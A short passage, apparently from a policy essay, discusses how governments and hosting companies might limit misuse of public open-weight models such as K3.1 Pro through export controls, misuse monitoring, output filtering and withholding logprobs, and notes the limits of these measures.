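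Governments have few options once a model is public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Hosting companies are an obvious chokepoint for a model as large as K3.1 Pro, because few users have the hardware to run it themselves. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with hosts to monitor misuse. A host can also filter outputs and withhold logprobs, as the provider of a closed model can. These controls do not affect anyone with enough processors to run the model privately, and they become less useful as smaller models gain the same abilities.
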